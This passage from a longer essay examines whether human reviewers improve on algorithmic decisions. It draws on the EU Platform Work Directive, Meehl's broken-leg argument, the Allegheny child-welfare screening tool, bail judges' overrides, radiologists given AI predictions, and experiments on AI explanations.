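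An inspector would need different evidence too. The recruitment dashboard could log whether the manager opened each candidate's answers and how long she kept them open. If the log shows that she rejected 400 people in ten minutes, the employer will struggle to defend her review. The employer could also disable the reject button until she has opened the answers, though she might still click it without reading them.

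The same log would be weak evidence at Uber. It could record that two employees spent half an hour on Daniel's file, but the fact that mattered was not in the file. The inspector would want to see what they asked him, what he replied and how they checked it. Uber gave the Amsterdam court no such evidence for the three drivers who won, so it is unclear whether its staff failed to gather the relevant facts or gathered them but kept no record that Uber could produce.

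### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, deals mainly with the difficulty in Daniel's case. It covers people who work through digital platforms, whether as employees or self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, including temporary suspensions. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contract or consent.

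Article 11 provides for a review after the decision. The platform must give the worker a written statement of reasons by the day a suspension or termination takes effect. It must also provide a contact person to discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

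These duties would have helped the three Amsterdam drivers. They would have known what to answer from the statement of reasons, and the contact person would have had to hear their answer. The written reply would have left a record for a court to examine. The conversation is Daniel's obvious opportunity to mention the stadium.

Samira may gain less from the directive. It requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have competence, training and authority, including the authority to override, but it doesn't list the facts they must consider before closing an account. A manager could tell her that her average was too low, and confirm this accurately in writing, without reading any comments or comparing her with other drivers.

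Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and its effect will depend largely on how they enforce it. In the union's 2023 statement about the penalties, its general secretary James Farrar warned that the proposed directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments took enforcement seriously. The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam case worked.

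## Child-welfare screeners and bail judges: outside facts that helped and outside facts that misled

A closed road outside the stadium would persuade most reviewers that Daniel had not cheated. But a reviewer who phones drivers will also hear false excuses and true but irrelevant stories. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, described this difficulty in the 1950s using the example of a trip to the cinema.

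### Meehl's broken leg

Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because it leaves out broken legs, which are rare, and a man who has just broken his leg will stay at home whatever his habits are.

Most outside facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose the formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a man will go out tonight, or odds of nine to one. For a new fact to make a night at home more likely, it must be more than nine times as common on nights when men like him stay at home as on nights when they go out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. A cold might be twice as common on nights at home, which would halve the odds to 4.5 to one, or 82 per cent. An observer who hears the man cough has learned something relevant, but if he predicts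 a night at home he will be wrong about four times in five.

The same cold could justify an override in a closer case. If the formula had given 60 per cent, halving the odds would bring the chance down to 43 per cent. But if the formula already includes the man's recent illnesses, an observer who adjusts for the cold counts it twice.

An outside fact therefore justifies an override if the reviewer has good reason to believe it, the system has not already taken it into account, and it is strong enough to change the decision, given how confident the system's prediction was.

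Meehl warned that people too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the formula. Everyone is unusual in some way, so an expert who is allowed to override a formula can find a reason to do so in many cases, and the mistaken overrides may outnumber the good ones. Two American field studies, one of child-welfare staff and one of bail judges, measured how well reviewers chose when to override.

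### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A call screener at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hears an allegation of abuse or neglect and decides whether to "screen in" the call, which sends a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about the people involved, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal records and behavioural health, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. In the original version, one model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another the chance of a further call about the child. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the call. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

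Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool should help screeners miss fewer children at risk, spare families intrusive investigations when maltreatment is unlikely, and use data more consistently.

After the launch, a fault in the tool's database queries replaced some of its data with zeros, so a parent with several earlier cases could appear to have none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares each corrected score with the score on the screen and the screener's decision. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant giving false scores to people who decide about child abuse. The researchers could do the study only because the county was open about the fault.

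The study covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation.

The screeners' decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. Its errors could therefore have misled them, and the study provides some evidence of how people review a score. The screeners screened in about 45 per cent of calls both before and after, probably because the county investigates as many as it has resources for, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

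They also treated calls with similar scores on the screen differently, depending on a correct score that they could not see.

| Score on the screen | Correct score | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | All calls with the label | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory | Too low for the label | 57% |

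The screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. Calls that should have had the mandatory label had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score appeared, even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low. They were less good at noticing inflated scores, which made a clear difference to their decisions only in the highest range. Even there, they sent more than half of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation. (Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a correct score of 16 or 17 is still high.)

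The correct score is only the tool's own estimate, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what social workers decided after their visits. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the families for services if the score had been too low, and 15 per cent of the others. Social workers thus agreed with most of the screeners' decisions to investigate despite a score that was too low. Acceptance for services does not directly measure abuse, however, and the figures leave out families whose calls the screeners dismissed.

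### What the screeners could see

The tool had the wrong family history, but the screeners could look up the right one directly in the county's records, which the fault did not affect. They also had information from the call, which the tool did not use. A screener might hear from a teacher that a girl had come to school hungry all week, then open the family's file and find three earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. The file corrects the tool's input data, and the teacher's account adds an outside fact. The study cannot separate their effects.

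De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the records a key reason for the result. They add that the screeners had made these decisions without a score before 2016 and knew how to read a file. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. If not, a county could lose the ability to catch the next fault as its experienced staff leave.

The screen displayed the score without the data behind it. If it had shown "earlier reports: 0", a screener who had the file open might have discovered the fault. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners might also have trusted a summary and stopped examining the original data. A summary produced by the same queries would have repeated the mistake. This is a practical reason for the ICO's advice to give reviewers the "original facts" as well as the data the system used.

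For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed the county's screeners and observed them at work. The screeners weighed the score against details of callers' allegations that the tool could not take into account. They also knew that the tool predicted events such as a later removal from home, while they were mainly trying to judge whether the child was safe now.

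Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that following the scores alone would have produced a larger gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children than the screeners' actual decisions did. The result held in their *Extended Analysis* (2022), which repeated the calculations on updated county data. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. A summary by GroupLens (2022), a university research group, quotes one as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

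That worker discounted a fact the tool had used, rather than adding an outside one. Whether this was right depends on the question the worker had to answer. An old prison term may be irrelevant to whether a child is in danger this evening but still help predict whether the county will remove the child next year. If the question is about next year, a worker who disregards the record because it feels out of date may be making the mistake Meehl warned about. The smaller racial gap does not show that discounting the record was right, because decisions can become more equal without becoming more accurate.

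### Bail judges at the same release rate

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for things like age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It gave each defendant one score for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention.

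The judges received a report with the scores, the facts behind them and some outside facts, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. They usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They released 54 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained and detained 12 per cent of those it would have released. Overall, they overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations.

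The researchers wanted to know whether these overrides made the decisions more accurate, and there were two obstacles. One was that a judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, without disagreeing about who is risky. The researchers dealt with this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

*difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number, lowest scores first*

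Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20 per cent. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 15 per cent. The judge's rate is five percentage points higher, and leniency cannot explain the difference because both rates are based on releasing 80 people.

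The other obstacle was that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results came close to showing how that whole group would behave if released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent, and repeated this for each cutoff score the algorithm could use.

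An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

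Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everyone, the figure would have been 14.7 per cent. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges detained were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but even a gap of zero would mean that the judges had detained people without lowering the rate of misconduct among those released.

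### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it had used. Experience, gender, race, party and a law degree did not predict who did well. The only personal characteristic that did was a past career in law enforcement, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

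The researchers could not measure each judge's performance precisely, so they counted a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90 per cent probability that she did worse than the algorithm. Some high-skill judges may therefore have done worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, they reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill group increased it by 3.5 points.

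The groups differed mainly in how they used outside facts. To test this, the researchers modeled each group's habits from the facts the algorithm had used. High-skill judges did better than the model of their habits, so something outside those facts was helping them, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state. According to the researchers, who do not publish the underlying figures, neither fact was particularly predictive of misconduct. Both sound like broken legs because a court cannot easily remind someone it can't phone, and someone who lives elsewhere may go home and not return. The same judges were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community,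 although these facts did predict misconduct.

Some judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. In the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, low-skill judges released other defendants at a rate 5.6 percentage points lower. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Across all the judges, the extra detentions fell mostly on people the algorithm rated as low-risk, and release rates dropped by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants but by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not fall noticeably. A judge who has just heard such a vivid case may feel better informed, but she has learned almost nothing about the defendant now before her.

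The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to require money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to demographic facts, especially race. In court they were less likely to require money and more likely to order supervision, or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 without knowing what the defendant can afford can't tell whether he will be released. The survey is small and the judges may have described themselves favourably, but their answers are consistent with the court records.

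### Aims that the algorithm does not measure

Suppose a judge releases a father with a high risk score because his children have nobody else at home, and he then misses his court date. The release counts against her in the study, but she may have predicted the risk correctly and decided it was worth taking. If many judges reason like this, their results in the study may reflect their values rather than poor predictions.

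The researchers can partly answer this by pointing to the city's law. Judges there may consider a fact only if it is relevant to the risk of misconduct, and they have explicit instructions not to pursue other aims. They therefore cannot choose the purpose of a bail decision the way Alder and Bayview could each choose the purpose of a tenancy decision. The judge who released the father made a worse decision by the standard she is supposed to apply, even if one disagrees with that standard.

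Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges were pursuing other aims. To see whether low-skill judges tolerated missed court dates because they were concentrating on violent crime, the researchers counted only missed dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and the results were similar each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also examined whether judges were giving up some accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges still did worse in every group.

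None of these tests separates parents with children at home from other defendants, so they cannot rule out the explanation for the father's release. The researchers accept that if judges pursue aims the law forbids, the results do not prove that bad predictions alone are to blame. They also say their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims. Anyone applying it to Alder and Bayview would first have to choose between the landlords' criteria.

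Judges may also want to avoid blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they can point to a recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the same bank, explains that judges changed their decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same and they had no new information about the defendant.

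In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This is consistent with their main study, because a judge who follows only the advice to detain has not adopted the algorithm's whole ranking. The result suggests that making reviewers defer more often, without changing how they use information, may achieve little.

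### Why the results differ

The results do not show that screeners are better reviewers than judges, because the two studies tested different things. In Allegheny County, a technical fault had made the scores less accurate, and the researchers asked whether screeners noticed. In the bail study, the algorithm was working as intended, and the researchers asked whether judges could improve on it. Noticing that a score rests on missing data is easier than improving on a good score. Screeners might also have done worse than a correctly working tool if anyone had compared the two in the same way.

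Still, the screeners had a more useful kind of information. A screener who doubted a score could open the file and check whether the history was right. The judges' report listed the facts behind the score, so they could see how the algorithm had reached it, but most of their overrides could not have been corrections of faulty data. They had to find something the algorithm had left out and judge how much it mattered, usually without questioning the defendant.

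Screeners also had a description of what had allegedly happened to the child, which bears directly on whether to investigate. A telephone number is a much more indirect sign of whether someone will come to court. The screeners' criterion was also broader. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the tool's risk estimate is one factor in the decision, alongside the allegation, recent investigations and the agency's resources. A screener could decline to investigate a family that a colleague had visited the week before without disputing the score. Some overrides in Allegheny County were therefore not corrections of the tool, and counting them as corrections would make the screeners' judgement look better than it was.

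Feedback may be another reason, though neither study tested this. A judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come to court. When a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to another judge. A judge could therefore treat missing telephone numbers as a warning sign for years without finding out that this was wrong. After a screened-in call, a social worker at least visits the family and reaches a view, although De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report how often screeners heard the result. Screeners would rarely learn that they had wrongly dismissed a call unless somebody called again about the same child.

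Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the characteristics of released defendants who committed misconduct. But if a judge hears that ten of these defendants had no telephone, she may become even more suspicious of people without one. She also needs to know how many people without a telephone came to court as required.

Access to information does not help people who have become used to following the tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes what happened when an American immigration tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, even though it now made many more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule the releases that officers did approve. In Allegheny County, screeners rejected about a third of mandatory labels, even though a supervisor also had to agree to each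 rejection. So overrides can be frequent even when supervisors must approve them, but supervisors can also block the few that reviewers attempt.

### The tools and the evidence since then

Both studies describe how people used simple scoring tools introduced in 2016, so their evidence is up to ten years old. Allegheny County has since fixed the fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. In 2024 the county still described the score as one part of a "holistic consideration of risk" and said the screener made the final decision. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare.

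*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. The researchers suggest that workers without a score may have relied on stereotypes, and that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that workers narrowed a gap in the tool's scores. These findings are compatible because workers and a tool can each have biases that the other reduces.

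The city in the bail study stopped using its algorithm in March 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews with defendants, though the researchers describe the stop as temporary. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. A stronger algorithm would probably outperform even more judges. When the researchers compared the judges with a machine-learning model that used the same facts as the city's points system, the share who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

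They also propose adding to the algorithm the outside facts that the best judges used. If information about addiction helps to predict missed court dates, a model could use it in every case, including those where the judge would have overlooked it. The city would then have to collect that information about every defendant, which raises the same privacy problem as an employer's record of dentist's appointments. The model could also use only facts that occur often enough to leave a pattern in past cases, so a defendant who has just broken his leg would still have to rely on the judge.

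## Radiologists given a clinical history, an AI reading, or both

The bail judges saw the algorithm's scores and the outside facts in the same report, so researchers had to infer what the outside facts contributed from patterns in the judges' decisions. An experiment can measure this more directly by giving reviewers information in some cases and withholding it in others. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) separately varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's prediction.

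Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues wrote in their 2023 abstract that AI predictions did not uniformly improve diagnoses. In a revised version of August 2026, they stated more bluntly that, on average, the clinical history helped but the predictions did not.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 324 past cases from Stanford University's healthcare system. For each reading, radiologists saw the X-ray by itself, with the clinical history, with the AI prediction, or with both.

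The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. It can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy area in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely cause, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. It estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone, without the clinical history. The researchers explained this to the radiologists, showed them 50 example X-rays with the system's predictions, and required them to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting.

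The 227 participants were professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. Radiologists are expensive to hire and vary a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each one with herself where they could. They used three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
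- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI prediction and then read them again with it. They had the history for half of the patients.

For each condition, the radiologist gave the probability that the patient had it. Unless she had ruled it out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

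Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York to assess every patient. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50 per cent. A radiologist's error was the difference between the probability she gave and the specialists' verdict, scored as 1 for present and 0 for absent. If she said 30 per cent and the specialists decided that the condition was present, her error was 0.7.

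### What each kind of information did

Adding up the estimated effects gives the average error under each condition:

| Information besides the X-ray | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.226 |
| AI prediction | 0.229 |
| Clinical history | 0.217 |
| Both | 0.221 |

The history reduced the average error by 4 per cent. The AI prediction made no detectable difference, with or without the history.

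This was not because the AI was poor. It scored 0.85 on a measure of how well it ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. That was better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists did not ignore the AI either, since their probabilities moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's when they could see its reading.

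The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's prediction helped when it was close to zero, indicating that the condition was very unlikely, and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but harmed those who would have been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

The benefit of the history is less certain than it appears, because the five specialists whose verdict was used to measure error had also read it. When the researchers instead used the verdict of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history no longer reduced the error. When they used participants who had seen both, the history reduced the error by more than in the main analysis. This pattern could arise because the history contains real information about disease, or because it merely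 leads everyone who reads it to the same opinion. When the specialists' verdict was clear, the effect of the history was too small to distinguish from zero.

The finding about the AI depends less on the choice of verdict. Under five alternative verdicts, the AI's effect on the error ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019, so there was no substantial benefit under any of them.

### Too little weight, counted twice

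Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two errors. To separate them, they modelled how a radiologist's estimate changes when she sees the AI prediction:

*log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from her own reading)*

A radiologist who combines the two correctly has *b* = *d* = 1, and counts as evidence from the AI only what her own reading does not already contain. The radiologists' weights were about 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect". A radiologist who underweights predictions in general can still be misled by a wrong one, as in the mammogram experiment.

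The AI sometimes made diagnoses worse because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect, the other error, cannot explain this harm. A radiologist who adjusts her assessment in the right direction but too little changes only decisions she ought to change.

Suppose one patient in five has a certain condition, which is odds of one to four. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without. She multiplies the odds by four and gets one to one, or 50 per cent. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so its estimate is also 50 per cent. This should not change her estimate, because she has already taken the shadow into account. If she treats the AI's reading as new evidence and multiplies by four again, she counts the shadow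 twice and gets odds of four to one, or 80 per cent.

With the weights from the experiment, she would estimate about 59 per cent, when the right answer is 50. The two errors partly offset each other here, so correcting only the first would make her estimate worse. If her hospital persuaded her to give the AI its full weight, she would estimate 80 per cent.

She can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI had said 30 per cent from the same image. If it usually reads X-rays better than she does, she should lower her estimate of 50 per cent. But 30 per cent is higher than the 20 per cent she would expect for any patient, so if she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, she will raise her estimate instead. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the information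 correctly would have lowered them.

The model predicted that radiologists would update in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings, and in those the AI increased the average error by 0.042. In the 25.1 per cent where the model predicted an improvement, the AI reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, where the model made no firm prediction, the AI increased the error by 0.032. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether radiologists reason badly about probabilities or misunderstand what the AI does. But the model that includes both errors fits the data much better than the alternatives they tested.

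A loan officer could make the same mistake. Our applicant scored 480 partly because of four months of low income. If the officer notices those months in her account and treats the low score as another reason to refuse her, he has counted them twice. Knowing which facts the system used does not necessarily prevent this, since the radiologists knew the AI had used only the X-ray.

Forming an opinion first does not seem to prevent it either. The 35 radiologists in the third version recorded their own probabilities before seeing the AI's, and on average the AI helped them no more than it helped the others.

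*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system's value to a reviewer as what it adds to her knowledge, minus the damage she does by combining the two badly. If the reviewer and the system share little evidence, she benefits even if she double-counts what they share. If they share a moderate amount, a strong system improves her decisions but a weak one makes them worse. If they share nearly everything, she should never use the system as an aid, however accurate it is. These are mathematical results about an idealised reviewer, but they explain how an accurate output can be less useful to her than a few lines of clinical notes.

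In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on information the reviewer is not already using. Such a system might be less accurate alone but more useful to the reviewer. He also suggested training people to combine several pieces of information, which he called a hard task.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases between the AI and radiologists. The AI would decide those in which its prediction is confident, and radiologists would decide most of the others without seeing the prediction. Even a hospital that cared a great deal about missed disease would involve a radiologist in only about half of the decisions about cloudy areas in the lungs. The rest would have no human involvement, so the legal restrictions on solely automated decisions would become relevant again.

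### Later studies

CheXpert is an old system, dating from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for generative AI. They also studied single readings in a simulation, without the feedback or practice that might teach radiologists to use the AI's predictions better.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) later asked people online to check facts using AI predictions. These participants also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than because they distrusted the AI. They made less effort when the prediction was confident. The best policy was again to automate the cases where the AI was confident, but this time to show people its prediction in the uncertain ones, although showing it added a negligible benefit. The latest version (2026) reports the same findings.

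Evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers five years of clinical use of an AI system that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both found no clot in 54 per cent of follow-up scans. Some of those overrides may have been mistakes, but clots also dissolve with treatment, so a clear scan later does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong.

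In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), by contrast, radiologists became more accurate and more consistent with AI support, and their confidence better matched how often they were right. The AI also improved with the radiologists' support. So double counting does not cancel out the value of AI in every kind of scan. One possible reason, based on Amin and colleagues' model, is that the AI detected things in these scans that the radiologists had missed, but the study did not test this.

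### Whether explanations expose mistakes

If a reviewer cannot tell how an output relates to what she already knows, an obvious response is to explain the output to her, and reviewers ask for this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of experts in psychology and computer science spent 20 minutes checking an AI system's marks for 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know more about the system's abilities and how it reached its decisions. The workshops did not test whether that knowledge would have helped them find more wrong marks.

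Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran such a test with used cars. They asked each of 240 people, who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not in the trade, whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, a language model. Three independent car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right in 75 per cent of them.

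They assigned participants at random to four groups of 60. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The second also saw two separate verdicts, one that the AI had based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its own explanation. Combining the groups gives the effect of each addition:

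| | Accepted the AI's verdict when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people accept more correct verdicts but did not help them catch wrong ones. The share of wrong verdicts they caught fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. People who saw the separate verdicts caught significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes.

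Participants with explanations were still right more often overall, by about three percentage points, because the AI was right three times out of four and they agreed with it more often. The separate verdicts seemed to help a little for the same reason, but the gain was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the separate verdicts would have made their decisions slightly worse. This matters for organisations that send reviewers only doubtful cases, where the system is likely to be wrong more often than usual.

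The best group decided only 66.9 per cent of cases correctly, whereas accepting every verdict without looking at the car would have been correct in 75 per cent. Participants rejected about 30 per cent of the verdicts, and more than two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

When the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, people took this as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. When the verdicts conflicted, people's decisions did not change, so the comparison affected them only when it favoured the AI. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign outside the experiment, so it was reasonable to notice it, but participants had no way of finding out how informative it was here.

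Professional knowledge offers some protection against wrong AI answers, but perhaps not when the AI gives reasons for them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasons, 66 per cent of the tutors' decisions were wrong, compared with 76 per cent of the other group's. When it gave written reasons for a wrong answer, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Both groups did better on these questions without an AI suggestion.

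Mishra and colleagues summarise similar earlier results. A meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. In some experiments, explanations made people accept more wrong outputs. The clinicians choosing antidepressants in 2021 were another example. Newer language models write more fluent explanations, but in the used-car experiment these were no better at exposing mistakes.

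### Explanations that a reviewer can check

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes methods that get people to consider the evidence for themselves from methods that help them understand the system and its reliability. An explanation of a single output can do either, or simply present a case that the output is right.

Suppose the bank's system outputs "her overall financial profile indicates elevated risk" as the explanation for our applicant's score. The loan officer can believe this or not, but he can't check it. If the explanation is instead that her income was low from March to June, he can look at her account, see that this is true, and ask why. He may refuse her after either explanation, but the second gives him a way to discover that the refusal is wrong.

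A reviewer may be able to check the reason given for a conclusion without being able to check the conclusion itself. If the reason given was that a car had done 140,000 kilometres, a participant could confirm this in the listing but still not know whether €9,000 was too much. Confirming the mileage might even make him more confident in a wrong verdict. This may be one reason why explanations did not help in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, even though the photographs and specifications were on the screen. An explanation of an arithmetical error would be much more useful, because anyone who follows it can redo the sum.

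Earlier research that Mishra and colleagues review supports the distinction. People's ability to verify a claim independently predicts their reliance on an AI system better than having an explanation does. In *AI Knows Best?*, highlights that directed people back to the original text did not noticeably increase their acceptance of wrong answers.

The best evidence for explanations comes from designs that give people a reason to doubt the output. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which people accepted fewer wrong outputs when shown reasons the AI might be mistaken instead of the usual reasons in its favour. In another experiment in Mishra and colleagues' review, explanations that contradicted themselves reduced people's reliance on wrong outputs in particular. Requiring people to think before they accept an output also reduces over-reliance, but it takes more effort, which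 may be too much for a manager with 600 job applications.

A check's source and content can also affect whether it helps people judge a claim, and a high accuracy rate does not guarantee that it will. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a randomised experiment with political news headlines. The AI correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but readers who saw its fact checks became no better at telling true headlines from false. Readers who saw fact checks written by people did improve.

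### Relevant but not useful

The AI's prediction in the radiology experiment was relevant because it could change which diagnosis was best supported. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that someone who combined it perfectly with a typical radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88, better than the AI alone or most of the radiologists alone. But the radiologists who saw the prediction did no better than those who did not.

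Judging by the experiment, a hospital that gave its radiologists the image, the patient's history and the AI's prediction would get no more accurate diagnoses than if it left out the prediction. An inspector would still find little to criticise, because the radiologists would know what information the AI had used and how well it performed, and would be free to disagree with it.

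## Why the cases do not yield one list

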